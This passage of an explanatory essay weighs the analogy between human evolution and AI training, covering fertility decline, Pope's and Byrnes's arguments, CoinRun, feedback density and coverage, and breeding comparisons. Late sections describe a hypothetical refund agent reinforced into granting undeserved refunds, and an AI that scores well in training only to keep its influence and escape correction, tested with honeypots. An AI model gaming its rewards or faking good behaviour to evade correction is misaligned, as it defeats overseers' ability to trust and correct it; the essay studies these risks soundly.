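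*Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* (2021) found that short parents, who tended to be poor in that region, were more likely to stop having children once they had a certain number. Tight budgets alone may have led them to stop. Parents like these might be the ones who start a fertility decline. Their children grew up taller, on average, than the children of parents who did not stop.

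Kaplan and colleagues offer an explanation of why people came to want fewer children. Among foragers, wealth is mostly food. A woman who eats better gains weight and ovulates again sooner after a birth, as the heavier Ache women did. More income therefore leads to more children without anyone deciding to have them. Money in a bank has no such effect on ovulation, so a rich woman's extra income leads to more births only if she chooses to have them.

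That choice depends on how much each child seems to need. A couple who can spend a total of *I* on their children, and who spend *q* on each, can afford *I*/*q* children. With $600,000, they can raise six children at $100,000 each or two at $300,000. If their income doubles and they also double what they spend on each child, they can afford no more children than before. Foraging parents may reach a point where more food or teaching does little for a child. In a modern economy, another year of school can keep raising a child's future wages, so *q* keeps rising.

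Kaplan's team gives another reason why families end up even smaller than parents want. People who spend their twenties studying and building a career start late, and fertility declines with age, so some who planned two children have one or none. Contraception prevents most unplanned births, which no longer offset these shortfalls. It does contribute to small families, then, but by keeping people from exceeding the small number of children they already want.

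The pill, then, did not start the shift to small families and is not enough to produce it alone. Where parents want large families, as many did in Niger when fertility there was 7.3 births per woman, access to contraceptives does not necessarily reduce births to two. In the mismatch test, the trait is a readiness to invest heavily in each child and to pursue wealth and standing. The new environment is one where nearly every child survives, schooling raises earnings, and wealth no longer leads to more births.

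Through most of history, wealth and standing went with more surviving children, at least for men. In the Uppsala results, small Swedish families passed on wealth and standing but left fewer descendants. Yudkowsky's claim that the link between proxy and fitness lasted through the spread of farming and broke down in a burst of new technology fits these dates reasonably well, as long as that technology includes factories and schools as well as contraceptives.

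### Is a growing species failing?

Some critics, such as Jacob Cannell in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, deny that humans have departed from fitness at all. Cannell sees humans as a success for evolution because there are so many of us. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000, and in his view it doesn't matter to the score whether individuals think about fitness. A real failure, he argues, would be a species that became intelligent and then died out because it stopped reproducing, and no such species has turned up in the fossil record.

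Cannell adds in a footnote that forms of the condom are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives. He gives no source, and people may have had these methods without many of them using them to avoid having children. His general point is still somewhat persuasive, since people with some control over their fertility filled the planet. He also notes that many people do care about their descendants as such, including aristocrats preoccupied with bloodlines and modern parents who plan each birth.

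Commenters on Cannell's essay replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to the alternatives, not large populations. One of them, TekhneMakre, imagines a gene A that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others but makes everyone in the species, carriers included, reproduce slightly less. A gene B does the reverse. If the habitat can support only a limited number of individuals, A spreads to every member of the species and B disappears, even if the species then dies out.

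Cannell answered that if a species can succeed on a measure by going extinct, the measure doesn't capture what evolution is about. He also pointed out that selection works on groups and species as well as on single genes. That is true, but selection within a species is generally much faster, and biologists use it to explain most adaptations.

The dispute over the right score matters less than it seems, because even a very large population can be smaller than it could have been. Most human population growth since 1800 came from falling death rates, and it continued as couples in one country after another chose to have fewer children. The Swedish cohort belonged to a very successful species, but its members could have left many more descendants than they did.

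Cannell is more convincing when he says that a shortfall is not a collapse. Selection also continues. Suppose 1 percent of a population belongs to a group whose members average four children, while everyone else averages 1.6. If all the children keep their parents' habits, the group will make up about half the population after five generations. The Amish have grown in roughly this way. Some commenters expect people like these to eventually make up most of the world's population, though another doubted that their descendants would all resist the pressures that have lowered fertility everywhere else.

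Kaj Sotala, a writer on psychology and AI, has a different objection. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time and is not a fixed target for human evolution. His example is bacteria that make a poison and its antidote. Selection favours these bacteria in some conditions, and in others it favours bacteria that save energy by making neither. On this view, evolution was never training organisms towards one goal, so it makes little sense to say that humans abandoned that goal. Sotala adds that most people still want children, and that birth rates have been falling for too short a time to show where the trend will end.

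Much of this is right, and it counts against describing ancestral humans as built to have as many babies as possible. The traits that selection favours do change with conditions. But testing for an outcome gap only requires comparing the choices open to people at one time and place, to see whether those who had more children left more descendants. In Uppsala they clearly did. Sotala's bacteria would pass a similar test in each condition once selection had had time to work. Humans in rich countries are failing it now, perhaps because selection has had only a few generations to respond.

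### How much of the gap is new

The gap is best measured in surviving children, because a birth added less to reproductive success when half of all children died. On the least favourable reading of the older evidence, 15 births was the best number and every woman could have that many. At average African survival odds, a mother of seven could then expect 5.7 survivors, about a third fewer than the 8.5 for a mother of 15. The Dogon figures suggest a much smaller shortfall, because their curve peaks at fewer births and most women were near the peak.

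In Uppsala, where nearly every child survived, the average was 1.7 children. Families of seven or more were possible in that society, since 14 percent of the cohort had grown up in one. The average was about three quarters lower than seven and more than half lower than four. Modern couples are raising fewer children than most Dogon mothers did, even though they could raise more.

Most of the outcome gap in family size therefore seems to be new, and it opened before modern contraception arrived. The older part may make up anywhere from almost none to about a third of the gap, depending on how many downsides of childbearing the studies missed.

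## Are modern humans a trained system in a new environment or a fresh training run?

Eating refined sugar and having small families both look like the result of old drives operating in a new environment, much like the CoinRun agent's behavior in levels where the coin had moved. Pope argues that the comparison fails because nobody alive today learned anything in the environment where human drives evolved. People learn from modern food, schools and screens from the day they are born.

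### Two training runs

If a developer trains a system in environment A and it behaves differently when given inputs from environment B, that is distribution shift. If the developer instead trains one system in A and a fresh copy in B, the two will probably behave differently, but only because they learned from different data. Pope thinks humans are like the second case. A brain keeps learning throughout life, from rewards and from errors in predicting what it will sense next, so a forager and an office worker are the products of two training runs.

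CoinRun can show the difference. If the researchers had discarded their trained agent, scattered the coins and trained a new agent from scratch with a reward for touching the right-hand wall, the new agent would have run to the wall and ignored the coins. Anyone who wanted coins would be disappointed, but the agent would have learned exactly what it was rewarded for. On Pope's account, a person who loves ice cream is like this new agent.

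Some people live through a change of environment. Ache adults who left the Paraguayan forest in the 1970s brought habits they had learned as foragers into a different life and kept learning there. Their grandchildren, born after the move, better fit Pope's description of a fresh training run. But even a newborn is not entirely fresh, because its reward circuitry comes from genes that selection shaped in the old environment.

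### Ice cream, read twice

Yudkowsky used ice cream on the Bankless podcast to illustrate how optimizing for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. He said people evolved to want things like strawberries, honey and cooked gazelle, and then encountered a food with more sugar, salt and fat together than anything in the ancestral environment.

Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) explains the modern taste for ice cream step by step. Natural selection gave people circuitry that rewards eating sugary, fatty and salty food. When a modern person tries ice cream, this circuitry rewards them, and they become more likely to seek it out. Companies notice that people will pay for foods with this effect and make more of them. Learning doesn't go wrong at any step in this account, because the person comes to want a food that rewarded them.

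Whether this counts as distribution shift depends on what we take the trained system to be.

| | The genome as the trained system | The brain as the trained system |
|---|---|---|
| What training shaped | Reward circuitry | Tastes and habits |
| Training situations | Ancestral foods, such as honey and meat | Everything the person has eaten, including ice cream |
| Feedback | Number of descendants | Reward from the inherited circuitry |
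| Is ice cream new? | Yes | Only at the first taste |
| Effect of feedback since then | Very little, after so few generations | A stronger liking |

Both descriptions apply to the same person. Ice cream is a distribution shift for the genome, because selection set the reward for sweetness and fat before ice cream existed. The brain is still in training, and its training depends on that inherited reward.

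A simple learning rule shows what happens next. Let *V* be how much a child expects to enjoy ice cream and *R* the reward the circuitry actually gives. After each serving, the child's expectation changes to

*V* + *a*(*R* − *V*)

where *a* is the speed of learning. With invented values of 10 for *R* and 0.2 for *a*, *V* rises from 0 to 2 after one serving, 3.6 after two and about 8.9 after ten. Nothing in the rule refers to descendants. Doubling the number of servings a week would bring *V* close to 10 sooner, but would not change where it ends up. More feedback makes the child better at pursuing the proxy.

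The two proposed causes therefore interact, because the modern liking for ice cream requires both an indirect reward and a food that triggers it without a matching benefit to fitness. In the old environment, a child with the same rule would have learned to look for honey, which served fitness well. If the reward had instead tracked each meal's effect on fitness, a modern child would have learned to like ice cream only as much as it helped fitness.

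Learning also extends the old proxy to things that resemble nothing in the ancestral world. Solar panels attract insects because they resemble water. A child soon learns that a freezer holds ice cream, and learns to save pocket money for the ice cream van, although neither looks like a beehive or any other ancestral source of sugar. The people who run the van have learned what children will pay for, so human learning also causes much of the change in the environment.

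A modern human is a freshly trained brain with an old reward system. Pope is right that the brain's liking for ice cream is not a failure to generalize. But distribution shift is still part of the explanation, because the relation between reward and fitness has changed.

### "Don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions"

Pope argues that a person who got no reward from ice cream would not learn to seek it, and that developers can likewise keep an AI from learning bad behaviour by not rewarding it. He adds that this may be hard, since developers often use a learned reward function and don't know exactly what it rewards.

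One commenter on the post asked whether Pope's proposal was simply to use the true reward function. Pope answered that he wasn't proposing anything, only denying that ice cream illustrated the failure Yudkowsky had in mind. The commenter also argued that ancestral foods could not have distinguished evolution's intended function from its rivals. "Reward nourishing food" and "reward sugar, fat and salt" would have given nearly the same results for honey and gazelle, but they give different results for ice cream. Even a designer who knew which function they wanted could convey it only through examples, and might not think of the rival the examples needed to rule out.

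Pope replied that the ancestral foods were never part of a modern person's training data. He also argued that evolution's "intent" doesn't matter, because AI developers, unlike evolution, can choose the data and decide which actions to reward. This answers the commenter as far as the brain is concerned. But a developer who writes a reward function is in the same position as the genome, because the function will score actions that nobody has seen yet.

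Another commenter thought Pope had made a mistake that undermined the whole post. The commenter argued that even if developers never reward a bad action in training, the AI may still find one later in a world unlike its training, just as people found ice cream.

An AI that has stopped learning may take the new action because of a goal it already has, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran to the wall. Pope's advice gives little protection here, because nobody rewarded the CoinRun agent for skipping a reachable coin. People, however, learned to like ice cream from the rewards of eating it.

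If the AI is still learning, the new action may score well on its reward function and so be reinforced, much as reward circuitry shaped by foods like honey now reinforces eating ice cream. Developers often train language models by asking people to compare answers, fitting a *reward model* that predicts those judgements, and then training the language model to score well on it. The reward model learned from earlier answers but now scores new ones. Unlike natural selection, developers can look at the new answers, collect fresh judgements and quickly retrain the reward model.

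The first commenter accepted that an agent which does what its rewards reinforce has not misgeneralized. The commenter's concern was goal misspecification, in which people reward the wrong things because a simple reward is easier to write than a correct one. The two sides disagreed more about whether developers would avoid this mistake than about how a taste for ice cream develops.

### How much the human case proves

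Pope goes further and says the gap between human values and inclusive fitness gives no reason to expect extreme misgeneralization in AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that this sets an unusually strict standard for comparisons, since few historical comparisons would meet it if any known difference in mechanism were disqualifying. He also argued that if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness deliberately and strongly, that would surely have been reassuring about AI, so it must be at least slightly worrying that they don't.

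Pope compares how strongly two hypotheses about learning predict the difference between ancestral and modern human behaviour. The first, that learners simply come to do what their rewards reinforce, sounds fairly harmless for AI. It still predicts a large difference, because ancestral and modern humans learn from different experiences. The second, more worrying hypothesis, that training tends to instil unintended goals, also predicts a large difference. If both hypotheses make the difference equally likely, someone who gave each a 50 percent chance before looking at humans should still do so afterwards. If the first made it only half as likely as the second did, the same person should raise the second to 67 percent.

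Pope has the stronger argument about motives. No ancestral brain contained the idea of inclusive fitness, so it would have been astonishing under either hypothesis if humans had pursued it. Pope called the world Mowshowitz imagined nearly impossible, and we learn little when such an unlikely outcome doesn't occur.

Mowshowitz's other argument is harder to dismiss. If people are fresh training runs, he wrote, then what a system ends up wanting depends heavily on the data and conditions of its training, and developers keep changing both. Pope found this baffling and asked where else a system's aims could come from, since developers can affect a system only through such things as its data and the way it learns. That is true, but developers must then get those things right again for each new system, which is roughly what worried Mowshowitz.

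### The designer who went away

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. ("Sharp left turn" means a sudden jump in an AI's abilities in which it loses its good aims.) He therefore replaces evolution with an imaginary demigod, Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high inclusive fitness.

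Ev gives her humans a brain that can learn, then chooses its innate rewards, each for a sensible reason. She makes injury hurt so that people will avoid it, and she makes sugar taste good, especially when they are hungry. She tests some humans in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, some people plan their lives around the position of Jupiter. Others take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them, or hormonal birth control because they dislike how she designed their reproduction. She made people curious so that they would explore their surroundings, but their curiosity now leads them to stay indoors and play video games.

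Ev is intelligent, and she designs the rewards herself instead of waiting for mutations. When she returns, every human she meets is a fresh training run, with a brain that learned from modern life, yet she is still surprised. The two-training-runs objection therefore doesn't reassure a designer who must choose a reward function before knowing what learners will do with it.

Byrnes says that most of Ev's earlier creations surprised her when something external changed, such as the climate. Humans changed their own circumstances faster than any other species, by inventing things and building on earlier inventions. He expects that an AI that can do the same will create new options for itself, and that its makers will have trouble predicting which it will choose. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point when they say that nobody could easily have predicted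 the human taste for ice cream.

It is less clear whether Ev should be *disappointed*. Humans have not died out, and they may one day settle other planets. Byrnes imagines them replacing their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute. Ev might not mind, or she might think it a catastrophe, depending on whether she cared about DNA in particular. Her original design would have been the same either way. Whether there is an outcome gap depends on her criterion, which she never had to settle while DNA was the only option.

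One reader objected that much of Ev's design has lasted. Modern people still try hard to avoid injury, even from cars, which didn't exist when she tested humans. Similarly, an AI with a strong enough aversion to killing people might keep it while changing in other ways. The objection is fair for some drives, such as avoiding pain. Pain still usually accompanies damage to the body, so avoiding it still does roughly what Ev intended, although opioids have made pain a less reliable guide. But sweetness and novelty are now easier to get without the benefits they once signalled.

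Byrnes himself notes the most important difference, which is that AI developers can test a system before release and watch it afterwards, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years. He doubts that tests alone can give much confidence about a system that keeps discovering things, but he accepts that close supervision would change the situation if people actually provide it.

### What corresponds to what

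Much of the dispute comes from matching evolution to different parts of AI development.

| Proposed by | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of lifetime learning | Likely source of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Gradient descent | Thinking inside the trained network | A goal that fits the training cases but not later ones |
| The first commenter | A model's long initial training | Its handling of a single prompt | Examples that left rival goals open |
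| Byrnes, without Ev | Researchers' search over designs and settings | The training run | A reward or design the researchers chose badly |
| Byrnes, with Ev | Programmers who design the rewards and then leave | Training that continues during use | Inventions the programmers did not foresee |

Byrnes illustrates the third row with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code for training and running the player, childhood to the training, and an adult to the trained player. Evolution corresponds to an automated search over designs, if the researchers ran one. This is close to Barnett and colleagues' comparison of evolution with training a meta-algorithm.

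This third mapping fits the mechanics best, because a training run adjusts a network much as learning adjusts a brain, and networks and brains both usually start without the skills they end with. But the amounts of effort differ greatly. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation in total to tune the design of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, as it used for the final training run. In human evolution the imbalance was about a billion to one. OpenAI's researchers, unlike evolution, also understood what they were tuning for and could look at the result.

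The human taste for ice cream is a model for goal misgeneralization if gradient descent corresponds to evolution, but for misspecification if a training run corresponds to a lifetime, because in that case the reward itself was wrong. CoinRun is good evidence for misgeneralization whether or not human evolution is a similar case.

Pope has resisted the analogy between programmers and evolution, because programmers' reasons for choosing a method have nothing in common with natural selection. That is a good reason not to use evolution to predict which mistakes programmers will make. It matters less for predicting what happens after a mistake, since a learner will pursue a badly chosen reward no matter who or what chose it.

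Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, prefers to compare AI training to animal breeding, because breeders shape animals on purpose. He expects that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. With careful, continued breeding, this might hold until they were far more capable than anyone is now. A MIRI staff member replied that breeders start with an animal they already know well and have still produced bulldogs and pugs that struggle to breathe. The comparison captures the deliberate choice of what to select for, but a breeder works through genes, while gradient descent adjusts what the system has learned.

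### Learning during use

The second row of the table treats a prompt as a lifetime. That comparison seemed rather forced when chatbots answered one question at a time, but many AI systems now reason at length before they act, and some keep notes from one task to the next. Whether this gives them a second level of optimization depends on what changes during use and what later corrects those changes.

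*Long reasoning* does not change a model's parameters. The results stay in the model's *context window*, the text it can take into account at once. Developers commonly train such models by letting them reason through a problem and rewarding a correct final answer. If a model writes 50,000 words of reasoning for one reward, it takes many steps between corrections. But Pope counts 1.2 billion brain updates for each adjustment of human genes, about 24,000 times as many steps.

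The kind of correction matters more than the ratio. When the reward arrives, gradient descent adjusts the parameters that produced the reasoning, and the next attempt starts from the adjusted model. Selection can't adjust a brain this way. Pope suggests that anyone worried they have built an evolution-style inner learner should look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer process, but a model that is only reasoning doesn't update its parameters at all.

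Rewarding the final answer after long reasoning still directly trains the thing that produces behaviour, but the feedback is coarser. The reward gives little information about which of the 50,000 words helped, so a bad habit of thought can survive if it rarely changes the answer. Similarly, in Ackley and Littman's simulation, good reflexes protected bad evaluation networks from selection.

*Memory* is more like a second level. In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that the public models of the time could build on their own conclusions only within a context window or through further training by their developers. People, by contrast, permanently revise what they know. Stored notes partly close that gap. An agent that handles refunds for a shop might write down whatever seems to earn good ratings from customers. After six months, its behaviour would depend on its original training and on several hundred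 notes that were not in any training run. If other copies read the notes, this starts to resemble culture. Developers can also read and delete the notes, whereas natural selection cannot inspect or remove individual ideas.

*Updating the parameters during use* comes closest to the human case. Suppose the refund agent adjusts its own parameters after every conversation, using customer ratings as the reward. Its developers, like Ev, have chosen the reward rule but not the situations in which the agent learns. If customers give top marks for refunds they aren't owed, each such refund will strengthen the agent's habit of granting them, as each serving of ice cream strengthens a child's habit of eating it. Another commenter on Pope's post made this comparison in general terms, saying that once agents learn outside curated data, people choose "the reward mechanism, not the reward".

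A further reply in that discussion proposed that an AI doesn't have to learn while it works. Developers could record events the AI failed to predict, use them to improve a simulator, and retrain the AI there in batches, with rewards they have checked. The AI would learn more slowly, but someone would have a chance to notice the refunds before they became a habit.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay that tries to reconcile Soares, Pope and Byrnes, compares these cases by their *slack*, meaning how much an inner learning process can do before an outer one corrects it. Evolution left brains an enormous amount of slack. Training on human judgements of every output leaves little, while letting a system choose its own training data could leave a lot. The essay suggests counting the unsupervised steps between rewarded actions, as in a long chain of reasoning, though it says nobody has a good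 measure yet.

It also proposes training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then testing how well each agent's aims carry over to a new situation. If slack produces the gap, the agent with sparse feedback should stray further, even when both trained in the same situations. If the gap comes from what those situations left out, both agents should stray by about the same amount.

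## What can dense, direct feedback fix, and what can it not?

That experiment would vary how often an agent gets feedback while keeping its training situations the same. Arguments about evolution and AI often conflate these two factors. People who say developers have far more control over an AI than evolution had over humans may have any of four properties of training in mind. *Density* is how often, and in how much detail, a learner gets feedback on its performance. *Directness* means the feedback adjusts the parameters that produce the behaviour. *Coverage* is the extent to which training includes the kinds of situations the system will meet later. *Continued correction* means feedback continues after release.

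### What each property prevents

Suppose an agent makes 50 yes-or-no choices in each *episode*, or attempt at a task, and succeeds only if it gets them all right. Random guessing will succeed about once in 2⁵⁰ episodes, or once in a million billion. If the agent learns the result only at the end of each episode, then after 10,000 episodes it will almost certainly have had no reward to learn from. If it is told after each choice whether it was right, a single episode teaches it the whole sequence.

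Dense feedback therefore helps a learner that can't tell which of its actions mattered. The 100-day animal that valued only offspring had this problem, and a reward for sweetness avoided it. Developers who can score every step have less need for such proxies.

Directness matters once a learner has picked up a bad habit, because gradient descent can weaken the habit in the learner itself. In an online debate about how easy AI is to control, one commenter noted that evolution removes useless material slowly because it gets no separate feedback on each part. Gradient descent gets that feedback, and it reuses parameters so readily that a network often loses old skills while learning new ones, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*.

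But gradient descent changes only the parameters that affect the score in training. Give the toy program that learned to triple its input a second adjustable number, *v*, and a second input, *z*, which is 1 in some rare kind of situation and 0 otherwise. The output is now *wx* + *vz*. If *y* is the correct answer, the slope of the squared error with respect to *v* is

2(*wx* + *vz* − *y*)*z*

When *z* is 0 in every training example, this slope is always 0, and *v* stays at its starting value. Suppose that value is 5, and tripling is still correct when *z* is 1. If the first case with *z* = 1 has an input of 10, the program outputs 35 instead of 30, no matter how many examples it trained on. Many developers also use *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. That would fix this program, but only because 0 happens to be the right value for *v*.

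The CoinRun agent's training lacked coverage until researchers moved the coin in a few levels. Continued correction can help even in situations that nobody included in training. The tree-chopping agent became so skilled that it emptied the forest, but it was still getting feedback, so it learned to leave some trees standing.

### Half a million signals

With feedback at every step, a training run of 10,000 episodes of 50 steps each gives 500,000 signals. The number of signals that favour the intended goal over a proxy depends on the number of episodes in which the two differ.

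| | Feedback at every step | Feedback once per episode |
|---|---|---|
| All signals | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Corrective signals if no episode separates goal and proxy | 0 | 0 |
| Corrective signals if 1% of episodes do | Up to 5,000 | 100 |

With 1 percent coverage, 100 episodes carry corrective feedback. The 5,000 is a maximum because some steps in those episodes suit both goals. For example, a mouse may have to go down the same corridor whether it wants the cheese or the corner. Even sparse feedback with 1 percent coverage contains more information about the goal than half a million signals with no coverage.

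An ideal observer would need very few corrective signals. If the observer starts out believing that the reward is 99 times as likely to be for reaching the corner as for reaching the cheese, each signal multiplies those odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two theories. While the cheese is in the corner, both theories predict the same reward, so the ratio is 1, and the odds are still 99 to 1 after 500,000 signals. If a corrective signal is ten times as likely under the cheese theory, three independent ones bring the odds to about 10 to 1 in favour of the cheese.

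Gradient descent is much less efficient, and in the corner maze of Abdel Sadek's team, 1 percent was too little for standard training. A mouse that always runs to the corner already gets nearly all the available reward, so there is little pressure to change. More feedback can help here, as longer training did in the dish maze.

Density also includes how detailed the feedback is, and detail can sometimes make up for poor coverage. For example, an agent might write a plan before it enters the maze. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" lead to the same path when the cheese is in the corner, but a grader who reads the plan can reject the corner version. The two goals then earn different feedback in the original mazes, so the argument that training can't distinguish them no longer applies. This works only if the plan reflects what drives the agent, because otherwise the agent may learn to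 write "go to the cheese" while still heading for the corner.

### Five months or 50 years?

One online exchange tried to quantify how much denser AI feedback is than evolution's. It grew out of *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, a LessWrong post in which Sharmake (2024) answers Yudkowsky's list item by item. Yudkowsky claims that a fast rise in ability may break an AI's good aims. Sharmake replies that "our goals are much more densely defined" than fitness was, and adds that training on sparse rewards did not work for building capable AI. The point about sparse rewards is now out of date, since developers commonly train models to reason at length and reward them only for a correct final answer.

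A commenter doubted that the difference was so large, arguing that inclusive fitness amounts roughly to the number of grandchildren, which takes about 50 years to settle. For an AI, good behaviour over a year or even a month may be enough in practice, and the biggest training runs take months. Comparing 5 months with 50 years gives a factor of about 120. The commenter added that because AI systems think faster than people, five months of training might contain more consecutive thought than a human lifetime, and wanted someone to model and measure these differences.

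The reply was that mammals usually need thousands of years of selection to develop a noticeable trait, and that the standard examples of failure, such as birth control, took 10,000 to 300,000 years to appear. That would make these periods at least four to five orders of magnitude longer than five months. The arithmetic is fair, since 10,000 years is 24,000 times as long as five months and 300,000 years is 720,000 times as long.

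None of these figures measures density, though, which is how often feedback arrives. Fifty years is the delay between an action and its consequences for fitness. Five months isn't comparable to that delay, because it is the length of a whole training run, in which a model may receive millions of corrections. Thousands of years is the time selection needs to change a population. The 10,000 to 300,000 years before birth control spread mostly measure how long older conditions lasted.

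If 10,000 people in each generation supply one signal each, their number of offspring, then 10,000 years of 20-year generations supply 5 million signals, ten times as many as the training run above. But evolution's feedback was sparse relative to what each brain learned, and Pope's ratio of brain updates to genetic changes measures this sparsity.

Even the right measure of density would not measure coverage, the range of situations in which feedback is given. Feedback on every decision would have rewarded people for pursuing wealth and standing as long as these led to more surviving children, whether the environment lasted 50 years or 300,000. The more useful point in the reply, quoted from Pope, was that developers control an AI's data and rewards.

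### The case for direct training

Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to work with, but a language model learns about honesty, human welfare and even genetic fitness from text before its developers start shaping its conduct. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that gradient descent can tie such concepts to a model's behaviour, which evolution could hardly have done through a genome. Its example is a model that recognizes a distressed user's irrational belief and responds by gently questioning it. The essay also notes that a model may understand what developers want without acting on it.

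Another commenter raised a good objection to putting so much weight on concepts. Our ancestors may not have understood genetic fitness, but they knew what grandchildren were. A strong desire for as many grandchildren as possible would have tracked fitness far better than the mixture of comfort, curiosity and status that people pursue, but it did not evolve. So having the concept isn't enough for the desire to evolve.

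Gradient descent can attach a reward to a learned idea much more easily than genes can, because it can adjust whichever connections in the network contributed to a rewarded answer. Training still has to cover cases where similar ideas lead to different answers. The model has concepts of both helping the user and pleasing the user, and if the two led to the same answers throughout training, the rewards could strengthen either.

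Developers can address that by choosing cases where the two lead to different answers. Christiano made this argument in an earlier discussion with MIRI researchers. He said that evolution involved no effort to make its results hold up in new conditions, so the human case shows that the problem exists but gives little evidence of how hard it is. Someone training an AI to care about X would at least include situations where X and other possible goals diverge, and some where the AI appears to be unobserved. They could also use what they had learned about the AI's thinking to construct harder tests.

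Some situations are too dangerous to include for real, so Sharmake suggests using *honeypots*, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. For instance, a simulated world might contain a software vulnerability that engineers have already patched in the real world. An AI that tries to exploit it does no damage, and its developers can see what it would have done and correct it.

Developers also don't have to anticipate every kind of bad behaviour. Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* points out that they can penalize a new kind once they have seen it, whereas evolution couldn't select against a desire for ice cream before ice cream existed.

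### Dogs and their breeders

Animal breeders choose which traits to aim for, as AI developers do, but can shape them only indirectly, as evolution does. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* therefore treats dogs as a fairer precedent for AI than humans are. In about ten thousand years alongside people, dogs developed a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves have. Dogs of many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

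The essay doesn't conclude that superintelligent dogs would be safe. They might fill the world with ideal owners who loved them and played with them more than any human could, and push humanity aside to do it. Ordinary dogs also show that breeding doesn't cancel the effect of a changed environment. Shepherds bred border collies to control moving sheep, and in towns the dogs often chase bicycles and cars. The shepherds knew what they wanted and could judge the dogs well, but they judged them on farms with little traffic.

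Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, draws a more hopeful but tentative conclusion from breeding. He expects that humans bred to be friendly and *corrigible* (willing to accept correction) would stay that way across the present range of behaviour, which is a claim about coverage. Beyond that range he relies on continued correction, with the smartest humans who are still friendly running the breeding programme. He accepts that even this could plausibly break down, but only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities".

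Christiano expects a similar chain of supervisors for AI. Before anyone has an extremely intelligent system, they will have (or could train) a slightly less intelligent one that can help with the training. He also disputes Yudkowsky's picture of a drastic shift from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. Each new stage would be only a little outside what training had covered. And he thinks it is much easier to train for docility than for a precise and complicated goal.

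He states most of this without detailed argument, and he shares some of Yudkowsky's worries. He thinks there is probably no reward function that we would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximize as hard as it could. He is most optimistic about training in which the reward function improves alongside the system.

The MIRI staff member who answered the breeding comparison with bulldogs and pugs also pointed to tigers, which selection for camouflage left bright orange to human eyes because their prey can't easily distinguish orange from green. Training might similarly control only the features of an AI that developers check, and leave others to vary until they suddenly matter. Another participant replied that developers, unlike dog breeders, can specify billions of examples of what they want, and that neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit those examples. Both thought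 it mattered a great deal whether developers know how to choose the right examples, but they disagreed about how much the preference for simple rules would help.

### Seeing the shift coming

A designer can cover an unusual situation only after thinking of it or finding it by search, and it is easy to miss one. In a minor example from 2024, Google's Gemini image generator drew ethnically diverse Nazis because Google had tuned it to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. The requests were ordinary, and a user could find the problem in seconds.

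Coverage also isn't enough if the person giving the feedback misjudges what they see. One researcher, discussing how AI systems might cause harm after release, distinguished bad behaviour that went unnoticed in training from bad behaviour in situations too unlike the training ones. More varied training addresses only the unfamiliar situations. Unnoticed bad behaviour requires better judges, and dense feedback from a poor judge would reinforce the bad behaviour faster.

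Another researcher in that discussion thought the focus on distribution shift missed the main danger. Conditions change all the time, and humans became dangerous to other species because of skills they developed in their original environment and then used to change it. Such changes are hard to foresee, as Byrnes's Ev found. But they still create situations that training left out, so knowing their cause doesn't make coverage any less important.

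The hardest situation to include in training is one where the AI could escape correction. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that above some level of ability, an AI with almost any motive might score well in training, because scoring well preserves its influence. Good and bad motives would then receive identical feedback at every step. A honeypot, a staged chance to escape correction, could reveal the difference, but only if the AI believed the chance was real. Sharmake thinks developers can make honeypots practically indistinguishable from real opportunities, since they control all the data the AI sees. That is easier for a system that learns only from simulations than for one that uses the internet every day.

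An AI that isn't faking could still go wrong in an unfamiliar situation. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* treats this as a separate problem, which developers have to solve on the first attempt where safety is at stake. It argues that alien motives make the problem worse because their effects in a particular case are harder for people to predict. But it also describes current systems' good behavior and machine learning's existing success with unfamiliar inputs as somewhat reassuring.

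### Keeping up with the shift

Continued correction requires less foresight, but it has to be fast enough to keep up with change. One commenter pointed out that humans are still evolving too, so continued training alone doesn't distinguish an AI from us. The commenter hoped someone would model the speed of correction relative to the speed of change.

In a minimal model, new kinds of failure appear at a rate of λ a week, and developers can find and fix up to μ a week. If λ is 2 and μ is 5, developers keep up. If a more inventive system raises λ to 20, the backlog grows by λ − μ = 15 a week, and after a year 780 kinds of failure remain unfixed.

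Evolution's μ is tiny when it depends on new mutations. According to *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a mutation with an advantage of *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, so even a large advantage of 3 percent gives it only a 6 percent chance. In a population of a million, the same mutation may take another hundred generations to recur. At that rate, the first successful copy would take about 1,700 generations to arrive on average, or more than 30,000 years, and would then still have to spread. Selection on existing variants is much faster, as breeders have shown, but fertility across most of Europe fell in about 40 years.

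Retraining an AI takes anywhere from hours to months, so developers can correct mistakes much faster than evolution can. But the mistakes continue until the retraining is done. If the refund agent has 200 conversations a day and one customer in 50 uses a new trick, it grants four undeserved refunds a day. If the shop takes ten days to notice and four to retrain the agent, it will have granted 56 undeserved refunds. The shop can absorb that loss, and the next version will be better. Retraining can't reverse a permanent loss, such as cutting down the last tree in a forest that can't regrow.

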